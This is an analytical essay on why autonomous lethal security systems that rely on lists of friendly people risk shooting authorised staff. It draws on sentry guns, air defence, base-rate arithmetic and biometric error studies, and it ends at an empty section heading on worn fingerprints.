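# False positives in autonomous lethal security systems: why a list of friendly identities is hard to keep right

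## Weapons that decide whom to fire on, and the people they must spare

Once someone has switched it on, an autonomous weapon can select a target and use force against it without further human command. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, trace this core idea through the definitions of the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and many scholars. The idea is broad enough to include landmines and systems that have intercepted missiles for decades.

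An autonomous weapon that guards a workplace must spare everyone who belongs there. It can do this with a whitelist (also called an allowlist), a stored list of people or objects that the system must treat as friendly. The main danger is then a false positive, in which the system treats a friendly or harmless person or object as a threat. This error could kill someone, whereas at an office turnstile it would delay an employee for a few minutes at the reception desk.

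No state or company is publicly known to operate a weapon that kills people because they are not on a staff list. The evidence comes from machines that each perform some of such a weapon's functions, so any claim about the complete weapon is an inference.

### Sentry guns

A sentry gun is an armed turret that finds and follows people by itself. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) lists only three models, the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II from South Korea and the Sentry Tech from Israel. All three use ordinary and infrared cameras and detect people chiefly by heat and movement. They cannot tell a soldier from a civilian on that basis, let alone one employee from another.

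Samsung completed the SGR-A1 sentry gun in 2006 for the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. According to Velez-Green's *The South Korean Sentry* (2015), the gun can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile away at night, issue spoken warnings, recognise gestures of surrender and fire a light machine gun at up to 800 metres. It is disputed whether it can fire without a human command. In 2007 the leader of the Samsung team said that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers from "should" that the robot can also make the decision, and he cites Lin, Bekey and Abney's *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, in support. A company spokesman denied in 2010 that the robots could fire automatically. The team leader's remark is weak evidence, since an engineer could say the same of a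 gun with no automatic mode, and Velez-Green leaves the question open.

In most accounts of the gun in use, a person controlled when it fired. Human Rights Watch (2012) described it as firing "if a human grants the command", and SIPRI reports that each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Sources disagree about where it served. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) cited a Korean news agency's report that the army had placed armed robots at a guard post on the southern side of the zone for a trial, and Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* added that a remote command centre controlled the weapons. Velez-Green wrote that several units were reportedly in operation. According to SIPRI, however, the army never fielded the gun in the zone, where the 1953 armistice forbids weapons, but tested it in Afghanistan and Iraq and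 had retired it by 2017. A short trial in the zone that never became a deployment would explain part of the disagreement, but not the operational units that Velez-Green described.

According to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), a commentary and so a weak source, the Korean army halted an earlier plan for robot guards after a year of tests because the sensors missed people crossing the zone. These misses were false negatives, but trying to prevent them can cause false positives, since a sensor made more sensitive to catch every intruder will usually pick up more deer and friendly patrols as well.

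The Sentry Tech, which the Israeli company Rafael completed in 2007, guarded Israel's border with Gaza. According to SIPRI's short account, the system reportedly alerts an operator to a person in the watched area, and the operator then takes control, speaks to the person through the turret's audio equipment and decides whether to shoot.

The Super aEgis II has the best-documented automatic mode of the three. The South Korean firm DODAAM originally designed it to carry out every step without a person, including a spoken challenge to whoever approached. After prospective buyers reportedly worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, DODAAM offered three modes. With a human "in the loop", an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and gives the command to fire. With a human "on the loop", the gun can fire by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third mode, nobody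 supervises it in real time. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot*, a product listing, mentions both manual and autonomous firing, and IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* says the gun detects people and fires on them autonomously. Both describe the gun's capabilities. SIPRI's only evidence of how owners use it is DODAAM's own assurance, taken from a 2015 BBC article, that every current user had chosen the mode with a human in the loop.

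DODAAM has reportedly sold the gun to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use it to protect air bases and some critical infrastructure. Many people come and go at these workplaces, so they are the closest real counterpart to a site that needs a whitelist. SIPRI mentions no staff list there, but it does mention reports that DODAAM was working on software to tell friend from foe by features of the uniform. Because a uniform identifies a group rather than a person, this software would misclassify soldiers out of uniform and intruders wearing stolen ones.

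### Air defence and base protection

Air-defence systems have engaged targets automatically for much longer, and SIPRI counted at least 89 countries that own them. A radar detects an incoming missile, rocket or aircraft, and a computer ranks the threats and can launch the response. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, applies three tests, none of which establishes who or what the object is: whether it is coming nearer, whether it will hit the ship if it holds its course, and whether its speed is within set limits.

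Little public information exists on how crews configure such systems. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns like the Phalanx normally run with a human on the loop, because they are the last line of defence and have only seconds to act. Crews of longer-range missile batteries, such as the American Patriot and the Israeli Iron Dome, choose the mode according to the threat. On warships with the Aegis combat system, full automatic mode is only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

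The Centurion, a land-based relative of the naval Phalanx gun, can engage only incoming projectiles in the air, while the Phalanx can also fire on fast attack boats. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes similar limits on most sensor-triggered weapons, which have been defensive, fixed in place, close to their operators and restricted to set "target profiles" (stored descriptions of what the weapon may attack).

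Air defence systems also have the closest thing to a whitelist in military use. During operations, operators load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft into the system and use them to mark zones where it is safe to fire. Missile batteries often add IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge to which friendly equipment sends a coded reply. SIPRI notes that in practice IFF can positively identify only friends, and it is uncommon on close-in guns.

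A weapon that attacks only what matches a target profile should spare whatever it fails to recognise, whereas a system that relies on a whitelist endangers the people it fails to recognise. The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile, for example, carries a library of ship silhouettes and infrared models, and it should leave alone a ship that resembles nothing in the library. In *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, PAX worries that the Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone, could be used with face recognition against human targets. If it were, a person it failed to recognise would probably live.

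### A site with 2,000 people

Suppose that 2,000 authorised people work at a guarded site, and each passes an armed sensor four times a day, when they arrive, leave for lunch, return and go home. That makes 8,000 encounters with friendly people a day, or two million in a year of 250 working days. Intruders may not appear for years, so the base rate, the share of all encounters that are hostile, is tiny.

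Real systems provide evidence for separate parts of the example. Sentry guns show how an armed turret finds people and hands over to an operator, and air-defence batteries show how coded replies and automatic fire work. The evidence on face recognition and staff records comes from biometric testing and civilian access control, where an error does not normally kill anyone.

### From detection to engagement

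Six steps lie between Kim's arrival and a shot: the system detects, identifies, checks entitlement, classifies, decides and engages.

Detection means only that a sensor registers something of human size and warmth. Kim, a courier and a saboteur all look alike to it, and the sentry guns that SIPRI describes can do little to tell them apart without a human operator.

To identify Kim, the system compares a new image of Kim's face (or finger, iris or way of walking) with a template, the stored numerical description of the same feature. The template was made at enrolment, when the site first put Kim on the list and recorded Kim's identity and a biometric sample. The comparison produces a similarity score, and the system declares a match if the score is above a set threshold. The system must also be able to find no match, because software that simply picked the most similar of the 2,000 employees'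 templates would give every stranger at the gate an employee's name. Engineers call this open-set recognition, meaning that some inputs, in this case strangers, belong to none of the classes that the system was trained on.

The system next checks entitlement, the recorded permission of an identified person to be in a given place at a given time. Kim, for example, may be allowed in the pump house on weekdays but not in the control room on a Sunday. The system looks up entitlements in a database, where the typical fault is a stale record, an entry that no longer describes the person or their entitlement. If Kim changes departments on Monday and the personnel office doesn't update the file until Friday, the system will retrieve the wrong permissions for four days, even with a perfect face match. It can also retrieve the wrong permissions by mistaking Kim for a colleague.

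A weapon does not always check both identity and entitlement. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* describes the SGR-A1 as treating anyone in the demilitarized zone as an enemy, then using voice recognition and an access code. SIPRI's description of the gun mentions no code. A code alone would test entitlement but not identity, so it would pass anyone who had overheard it and reject a sentry who had forgotten it.

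The system then assigns a status. Kim is friendly if the system finds a match and the entitlement is valid. If either is missing, the correct status is unknown, meaning the system has identified the person as neither friendly nor hostile. A failed match doesn't show that the person is hostile, since rain on the lens can cause one. Classifying the person as hostile requires further evidence or a rule that treats absence from the list as sufficient.

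In the decision step, a rule or a person turns the status into an action, such as opening the gate, issuing a warning, calling a guard or firing. Engagement is the use of a weapon against the selected target. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, argue that the special danger of autonomous weapons is that a false identification can lead immediately to lethal action without human input. With software that only advises, someone must first act on the mistake. At the site, a smudge on Kim's template could cause the system to fire within a second or two unless the decision step includes something to stop it.

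### Identity, entitlement and intent

Who someone is, whether they are authorized to be there and whether they mean harm are separate questions, and almost any combination of answers can occur. A dismissed employee who comes back for a coat is known and means no harm, but is no longer authorized to enter. A saboteur on the payroll is known and authorized, but means harm. A firefighter from the next town is neither known nor authorized, but has come to help the people inside.

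A whitelist with correct entries can establish a person's identity and entitlement, but not their intent, because an entry made at enrolment can't record what the person will later do at the gate. Evidence of intent has to come from the person's conduct or from what they carry. Sentry guns reportedly have a few features for detecting such evidence: the SGR-A1 can recognise arms held high in surrender, and the Super aEgis II can sense explosives under outer clothing.

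The usual measure of such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is hostile than if they are friendly. Suppose 60 per cent of intruders and 30 per cent of employees cover their faces on a freezing morning. A covered face then has a likelihood ratio of two, which makes it some evidence of hostility, but much weaker evidence than a guard watching a monitor might think.

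Air defence mostly avoids this difficulty. A fast object on course to strike a ship is seldom harmless, so the Phalanx's tests of course and speed can largely replace a judgement of intent. The same tests are useless at a gate, because employees approach the defended point at walking pace and a saboteur can approach in the same way.

### One failure with two names

Biometric engineers and weapon designers use the word "positive" for opposite outcomes. An engineer means that the system has matched a person to its records, while a weapon designer means that it has identified a threat. When the system fails to recognise an enrolled person, the engineer records a false non-match, a kind of false negative. For a weapon that fires on people it does not recognise, the same error is a false positive. A false match, in which the system mistakes one person for another, is the engineer's false positive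 and can let an intruder past the weapon.

| Who is at the gate | Result of the comparison | Biometric term | Outcome if the weapon fires on the unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, enrolled | Recognised as Kim | Correct match | Kim passes, if the entitlement record is right |
| Kim, enrolled | Not recognised | False non-match | The weapon fires on Kim: a false positive |
| An intruder | Accepted as Kim | False match | The intruder passes |
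| An intruder | Not recognised | Correct non-match | The weapon fires on the intruder |

With the same cameras and software, a higher threshold makes it harder for a stranger to pass as Kim, but it also makes the system more likely to reject Kim because of a new beard or poor light. A high threshold is the cautious setting for a locked door, where a wrongly rejected employee can ring the bell, but on an armed system it puts more employees at risk of being shot. A supplier who promises "almost no false positives" may mean, as engineers do, only that the system rarely mistakes a stranger for an employee.

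## What a small error rate means when almost everyone is a friend

Kim's site had two million friendly encounters in a year of 250 working days, but many guarded sites, such as power stations and air bases, never close. If 2,000 people pass the sensor four times a day, 365 days a year, there are 2.92 million friendly encounters. Suppose one armed intruder also comes to the gate that year, though for many sites that estimate would be too high.

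A system that fails to recognise one friendly person in 1,000 would produce 2,920 false positives a year, or eight a day. At one failure in a million, it would still produce about 2.9 a year. With only one intruder a year, about a quarter of all alarms would then be for a hostile person.

People tend to guess a much higher share because they think about how accurate the test is and forget how rare its target is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of having it.

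### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let P(H) be the share of encounters that are hostile and P(F) the share that are friendly. Let E be a piece of evidence, such as a failed match, and P(E|H) its probability when the person is hostile. The share of all encounters that are hostile and produce the evidence is P(H) × P(E|H). For friendly people it is P(F) × P(E|F). Dividing one by the other gives Bayes' rule:

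P(H|E) / P(F|E) = [P(H) / P(F)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|F)]

The left side is the odds of hostility given the evidence. It equals the odds before the evidence, which follow from the base rate, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

At the site, the odds that a person is hostile are 1 to 2.92 million before the system checks them. If the system rejects every intruder and one friend in 1,000, a failed match has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and raises those odds to 1 to 2,920. When the system fails to recognise Kim, the probability that Kim is hostile becomes about a thousand times higher, but it is still only about 0.03 per cent.

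Axelsson did the same calculation for a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent are real. The detection rate matters far less. If the first detector caught only 70 per cent of intrusions, 58 per cent of its alarms would still be real.

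*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) expresses this condition in counts. Alarms become unreliable once the expected number of false alarms is comparable to the expected number of true ones. At the site, those numbers are 2,920 and one. Very low false alarm rates have also been hard to reach in Axelsson's field, computer intrusion detection. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still raised a false alarm on about one harmless event in 100, and rare exceptions reached one in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to a system that checks faces at a gate, although these particular rates can't be assumed to hold there.

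### The most that a failed match can prove

If the system fails to recognise a fraction *f* of friendly people, the probability of a failed match is *f* for a friendly person and at most 1 for a hostile one. The likelihood ratio of a failed match, hostile to friendly, is therefore at most 1/*f*.

Better rejection of strangers barely helps. If *f* is the fraction of friends the system fails to recognise, a system that wrongly accepts one intruder in ten has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/*f*, and one that never accepts an intruder has a ratio of 1/*f*. For a rejected person at the site to be as likely hostile as not, *f* would have to be one in 2.92 million. For that person to be 99 per cent likely to be hostile, *f* would have to be about one in 289 million, or one unrecognised friend in 99 years of traffic.

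A very low similarity score is stronger evidence that a person is not a friend than a score just below the threshold is. The same limit still applies, with *f* now standing for the share of friends who score that low. An employee in a gas mask may score as low as any stranger.

Other evidence can raise the odds further, but only to the extent that it adds new information. A covered face on a freezing morning had a likelihood ratio of two in the earlier example, but this can't be multiplied by the 1,000 for a failed match, because a covered face also makes the system more likely to fail to recognise a friend. If it fails on one in four employees with covered faces, then among people with covered faces a failed match has a likelihood ratio of at most four. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore at most eight, rather than 2,000.

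### What each mistake costs

Odds alone do not settle whether to fire, because the two possible mistakes may do very different amounts of harm. Let *p* be the probability that the person is hostile, *K* the cost of killing a friend and *M* the cost of missing an attacker. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *K*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Firing is the cheaper choice only if

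*p* / (1 − *p*) > *K* / *M*

The weapon should fire only if the odds that the target is hostile exceed the harm of killing a friend divided by the harm of missing an attacker. If the two harms are equal, the target must be more likely hostile than not. If a missed attacker would kill 100 people and every death counts the same, any odds above 1 to 100 are enough.

When *f* is one in 1,000, the odds that a person who fails the match is an attacker are 1 to 2,920. Shooting would be justified only if missing an attacker were more than 2,920 times as bad as killing a friend. Only 2,000 people work at the site, so by a count of deaths, even the risk of an intruder who was certain to kill all of them would not justify shooting an unrecognised person.

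*M* should count only the harm that a shot would prevent and a gentler measure would not. Suppose the destruction of a chemical plant could kill 10,000 neighbours. With *M* set at 10,000 deaths, the plant passes this test, and the rule permits eight shots a day at employees. But if a locked inner gate would stop 99 intruders in 100, *M* falls to 100 deaths, and the rule again forbids the shot.

Research on soldiers and on speaker recognition uses the same reasoning. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian defence research, describes how to use the share of enemies among the targets and the value of each outcome to calculate the best readiness to shoot. NIST, the US standards institute, scores speaker-recognition systems by adding their two error rates, each weighted by how serious the error is and how often the situation arises. It treated missing the right speaker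 as ten times as serious as accepting a wrong one, and assumed that the right speaker is present in one trial in 100. NIST stresses that these values depend on the application. A system that scores well with them may do badly at a gate where friends outnumber intruders by millions to one.

### The trade-off curve

An engineer can draw the trade-off between false matches and false non-matches as a curve, with one point for each threshold. Better cameras or software can move the whole curve closer to zero, but changing the threshold only moves the system along it.

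*BioBind* (2026) includes a small test on photographs of 98 people from a face database. It measured how often the software failed to recognize someone already on file who returned with a changed appearance, and how often the software wrongly matched someone with one of the 97 other people. The test used thresholds intended to give false match rates from one in 1,000 down to one in a million for each pair of faces compared.

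| Intended false match rate per pair | Not recognised with glasses | Not recognised with mouth covered | Wrongly matched with one of 97 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 31.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 17.5% | 24.5% | 0.0% |

If a weapon used this software, the two middle columns would show employees it shot at, and the last column would show intruders it let through. With so few people, the values are uncertain (the 17.5 per cent could plausibly be anything from 10.5 to 26.6), but the direction is clear. When people covered their eyes, the software found no face in five of 98 images, and it counted those people as unrecognised at every threshold.

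A longer list also makes a false match more likely if the system compares a stranger with every template. With 2,000 templates and a false match rate of one in 1,000 per comparison, a stranger has about an 86 per cent chance of matching somebody, assuming the comparisons are independent. At one in a million, the chance is 0.2 per cent. A site that does not first ask people for a name or a badge therefore needs a strict threshold, which puts more of its own staff at risk.

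The best point on the curve depends on the base rate. At the loosest setting, the system accepts everyone, so it kills nobody and misses one intruder a year. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a stricter setting is an improvement only if it kills fewer than one friend a year on average, which again requires *f* to be below one in 2.92 million.

A designer could instead require several suspicious signals before the system flags anyone. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* analyses this approach. As the required number of signals rises, false positives fall very quickly, but the system also misses more real targets. If the required number is high enough, the system flags almost nobody.

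### "Unknown" as a decision

A system that must label everyone friendly or hostile has no good label for Kim on a rainy morning. Engineers can let it decline to classify someone, which they call a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to 1970 and distinguishes two reasons for using it. In ambiguity rejection, the system declines to classify a case where the classes overlap, as when a blurred image fits both Kim and a stranger. In novelty rejection, it declines to classify a case unlike anything in its training data, such as a firefighter from the next town. A weapon that fires on anyone it doesn't recognise would instead treat that firefighter as hostile.

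More training data will not always remove the ambiguity. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that it does not help when the measured features do not determine the answer. A million more photographs of employees, for example, would not enable a system to tell a person's intent from their face.

The classic rule for when to abstain comes from Chow's work of 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a person is hostile, and give both kinds of mistake a penalty of 1 and abstaining a penalty of *c*. The system should answer "hostile" if *p* is above 1 − *c*, "friendly" if *p* is below *c*, and otherwise "unknown". If stopping someone for a few minutes is one ten-thousandth as bad as a wrong decision, the system should call a person hostile only when *p* is above 99.99 per cent and friendly only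 when it is below 0.01 per cent. Kim's failed match gave a probability of about 0.03 per cent, so the system should answer "unknown".

When a system at a gate abstains from firing and issues a challenge instead, it delays an employee but may give an attacker time to act. Let *R* be the average harm an attacker still does after a challenge. If the delay to friends is negligible, firing causes less expected harm than challenging only when the odds of hostility exceed *K*/*R*. If a challenge stops nine attackers in ten, *R* is a tenth of *M*, so the odds needed to justify a shot rise tenfold.

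Chow's rule also needs exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says are impossible to obtain in practice. An alternative is to pick two points on the trade-off curve that minimise the total cost and abstain on scores between the two thresholds, but this requires knowing the costs of the errors, which are usually unknown too. The uncertainty hardly matters for the peaceful site, because the 1/*f* limit means no realistic score is low enough to prove hostility. Anyone the system does not accept as friendly should therefore count as unknown.

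With *f* at one in 1,000, the site would have eight unknowns a day, few enough for a guard to walk over and talk to each one. But the guard might stop taking them seriously. Axelsson, citing studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships, thought that most operators would lose faith in a device once half its alarms were false. At the site, 2,920 of every 2,921 alarms would be false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar problem at companies with few hackers among their users, where acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise.

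### The same person fails every time

The calculation so far has assumed that each encounter carries the same small, independent risk of error. In reality, errors are concentrated among people whose attributes have changed since enrolment, and an average of one in 1,000 can hide very different patterns of error.

Each employee passes the sensor 1,460 times a year. If every pass carried the same independent risk of error, the system would fail to recognise about 77 per cent of employees at least once. The weapon would kill each of them at the first failure, so about 1,500 people would die, fewer than the 2,920 alarms suggest. If instead two employees have useless templates and fail every time, while everyone else always passes, the average error rate is still one in 1,000, but the weapon kills two people, probably on the first morning.

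Clustering thus reduces the number of deaths for a given average error rate, but the deaths continue as long as people keep changing. If injury or surgery makes 100 employees a year unrecognisable, the weapon kills about 100 people a year, each at the first encounter after the change. When Kim's face is bandaged, *f* and the likelihood ratio of a failed match are both close to 1, so the failure is almost no evidence of hostility, whatever the system's average error rate.

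A second check does not solve this. If errors were independent, one friend in a million would fail twice in a row, and the likelihood ratio could reach a million. But if half the failures come from people who fail every time, about one friend in 2,000 still fails twice, and the likelihood ratio is at most about 2,000.

Testers have long known that error rates differ between people. *Measuring Verification Device Error Rates* (Watson, Johnstone and Driscoll, 1987) compares the users of a recognition device to a crate of biased coins, each with its own chance of coming up wrong. It says that most security applications need only the average error rate. That is reasonable for a door, where a user who is often rejected can enrol again, but not for a weapon. Repeated failures by one person also distort a test's statistics, and *Approximate Confidence Intervals for Estimation of Matching Error Rates*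 (Atkinson and Schuckers, 2004) proposes a correction.

The best-known evidence comes from voice recognition. In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (1998), Doddington, Liggett and colleagues called speakers who are unusually hard to recognise "goats" and warned that they are a particular problem for entry control. In an analysis of 39 women, the quarter who were hardest to recognise accounted for 75 per cent of the misses. That figure is fragile because it rests on about five misses at most (1 per cent of 535 genuine trials). The statistical tests on the similarity scores are firmer evidence, and they showed clear differences between speakers. Doddington and colleagues cautioned that part of the effect might come from the telephones people used.

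Newer research on iris recognition shows a similar pattern. In *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025), stable differences between children accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in performance, and failures were concentrated among children whose irises were persistently difficult to photograph. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) disputes that goats are a fixed class, because in its iris tests who counted as a goat changed with the system's settings. If so, a site could not rely on a permanent list of employees at risk, and would have to identify them again after every change of settings.

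Good images can remove much of the problem. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) reports a comparison of frontal face photographs that produced no false non-matches at the chosen threshold. All 24 false matches were between identical twins, so even these errors were concentrated among particular people. A sensor that films people walking through rain will not get images that good.

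### During an attack

A defender of such weapons could reply that nobody would switch them on in peacetime, and that the base rate is far higher in an attack. With a good detector, a failed match makes hostility about as likely as not once the base rate is about equal to *f*. Axelsson's guess that intrusions would have to make up 30 per cent or more of events to change his conclusion is therefore much too high for such a detector.

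In 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, American and allied Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Board rounded this to 4,000 friends for each enemy. At that ratio, if a system failed to recognise one friend in 1,000, four in five of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. If it failed to recognise one in a million, more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be for enemies. The ratio the batteries faced was probably higher than 4,000 to one, because several of the 60 batteries could observe the same aircraft. The Board put possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, enough for even very improbable failures to cause deaths. Patriot did shoot down two coalition aircraft, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the US Army no longer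 uses the system's automatic mode because of friendly-fire incidents.

Suppose 20 attackers storm Kim's site while all 2,000 employees are there. With *f* at one in 1,000, the system fails to recognise two employees and up to 20 attackers, so the odds that an unrecognised person is hostile are up to 10 to 1. If both mistakes are equally bad, the rule permits firing at those odds, and the objection is right to that extent.

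But *f* would rise above one in 1,000 during an attack, because employees would run, crouch, put on smoke hoods and hold their arms over their faces. If the system failed to recognise one in ten of them, 200 employees would be unrecognised alongside the 20 attackers, and the odds that an unrecognised person was an attacker would be 1 to 10. Police and ambulance crews from outside would lower those odds further, because they are not on any list.

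Someone or something must also tell the system that an attack has begun. Suppose that only one attack alarm in ten is real, that the rest are drills, faults and misunderstandings, and that *f* stays at one in 1,000. Over ten alarms the system would fail to recognise 20 employees and 20 attackers, so the odds that an unrecognised person is an attacker would be even rather than 10 to 1.

Expecting an attack can affect human judgement in a similar way. In an experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the people they met were friendly, neutral or hostile. When the instructions warned of a general threat, the reservists mistook friendly or neutral people for enemies slightly more often, but did not become significantly better at spotting real enemies. The effect was marginal, and the experiment tested people rather than machines.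 An automatic system with a higher assumed base rate of enemies would accept weaker evidence by design.

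## When a person's face, body or gait changes

So far *f*, the share of friendly people a system fails to recognise, has been an assumed figure such as one in 1,000. In practice it depends on how much people have changed since enrolment and on how clearly the camera captures them.

### From an image to a score

Face recognition software first finds a face in the picture and turns and scales it to a standard position. A neural network then converts it into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. Training has made these vectors similar for two pictures of the same person and different for two people. The software compares the new vector, *x*, with the template, *k*, which is the vector from the enrolment photograph. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

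*s* = (*x* · *k*) / (|*x*| |*k*|)

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The system accepts Kim if *s* reaches the threshold.

Engineers set the threshold by comparing many pairs of strangers. For a false match rate of one in a million, they choose a score that only one pair of strangers in a million reaches. The threshold depends on how alike strangers look and how much risk the owner accepts, so it stays the same when Kim's face changes.

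Suppose the threshold is 0.50, and Kim's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Kim then scores below the threshold about once in 2,300 passes. If a bodily change lowers the average by just 0.06, to 0.64, this happens about once in 100 passes, more than twenty times as often. The rate rises to one pass in six at an average of 0.56 and five in six at 0.44.

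Newer software is better at matching a face that has changed. Grother's *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, uses two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. One gave the pair a score that 48 per cent of pairs of strangers would also reach. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

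IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a biometrics company, says its latest entry in NIST's search test made over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. The company is describing its own product and gives no absolute rates. If *f* at Kim's site fell by 40 per cent from one in 1,000, the system would still fail to recognise nearly five friendly people a day.

The causes of the remaining errors have changed less than their number. NIST (2019) attributed most of them to long-term ageing, facial injury and poor images. Seven years later, Grother listed the causes as very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injury. In the 2019 test, at least 5 per cent of images produced scores too weak to separate true matches from false ones. The search often still ranked the right person first, but a human had to decide whether the match was correct.

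### Ageing

The main finding of *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* is that an adult's face varies more from day to day than it changes with age over two or three years. A German test centre enrolled 492 people, with an average age of about 31, and photographed them repeatedly between June 2022 and February 2025 in a studio with fixed lighting. The researchers kept 2,476 recordings with a neutral expression and no glasses, and measured how far each later score had fallen below the person's starting score. Because the studio removed most differences in light and angle, daily variation at an outdoor gate is probably larger.

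The researchers fitted one straight line to everybody's scores. Such a line gives the average loss per day, but it hides people who change unusually fast. Grother, using irises as his example, recommends a mixed-effects model instead, which can be written as:

score = (β₀ + *b*ᵢ) + (β₁ + *c*ᵢ) × time + random error

Here β₀ is the average starting score and β₁ is the average change per year, and *b*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ are person *i*'s departures from those averages. The individual slopes matter most for an armed system, because it is likely to shoot the employee whose scores fall fastest.

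Best-Rowden and Jain, of Michigan State University, had earlier applied this kind of model to large collections of police photographs and, according to *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, found a measurable decline in accuracy over long periods. Police take such photographs at irregular intervals and under varying conditions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of ageing from other causes. *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (2019) found the same downward trend with three recognition programs. It also found that two pictures of an older person tended to look less alike than two pictures of a younger person taken the same number of years apart.

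Grother presents much larger tests, in which software searched for 3.8 million border photographs among 1.6 million enrolled people. Misses rose only slowly between 10 and 15 years after enrolment, the range he showed. Recognition was best for people aged 30 to 60 and much worse for teenagers. One algorithm missed 15.5 per cent of females and 22.3 per cent of males who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier, though some algorithms did much better. A site with 2,000 people should also do better with the same software, because its shorter list allows a less strict threshold.

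A military base with family housing could have children on its list. In *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017), software could recognise 99 per cent of children for only two to two and a half years, at a threshold with a false accept rate of one in 10,000. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024) followed children enrolled at ages three to five. The software recognised 97.8 per cent of them up to two years later, but 63.1 per cent after six and a half to eight years. The later figure is less certain because it comes from only 20 children, down from 88 at the start.

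### Injury, surgery and covered faces

Injury can suddenly lower a person's score. Swelling changes the outline of a face, a dressing hides part of it, and a scar adds an edge that the template lacks. Neither of NIST's lists of remaining errors includes a rate for injury, and a single rate would not be very informative, since a cut chin changes a face much less than a reconstructed jaw does. Planned surgery has similar effects, but the site has advance notice of it.

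Weight changes usually take months and alter the cheeks and jawline more than the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth, so they should lower a face score gradually. They may matter more for systems that also compare body shape. A beard grows within weeks and can be shaved off in minutes. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* lists changes in beards, hairstyles and skin among the challenges for automated border gates, because passport photographs stay in use for years.

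Gender transition can combine several of these changes. Hormones can alter facial fat and hair over months or years, and some people also have surgery on the brow, nose or jaw. Each change could lower a face-match score, but none should alter iris patterns or fingerprint ridges. Tests that sort people only into men and women cannot measure the effect. A NIST iris test included some subjects labelled as neither male nor female, but there were too few for meaningful results, and the label would not identify people who had transitioned.

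Masks, helmets and visors cause two kinds of failure. The software may find no usable face at all, or it may find one and score it too low. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* combines them in one formula:

false rejection rate = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

The failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) is the share of images that yield no template, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of the rest that the software wrongly fails to match. Suppose a visor hides the face completely in 2 per cent of passes, and the software fails to match one in 1,000 of the remaining faces. The system then rejects friendly people in 2.1 per cent of passes, 21 times the advertised false non-match rate.

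In the test on 98 faces described earlier, covering the mouth pushed many scores below the strictest threshold. A designer could have the system compare only the eyes and forehead, but it would then have fewer features for telling strangers apart. In a passage that Grother quotes, Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to confuse twins and siblings, and that a mask raises that risk further. Protective gear also affects many people at once, since a whole shift may put on respirators for the same job.

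### Worn fingerprints

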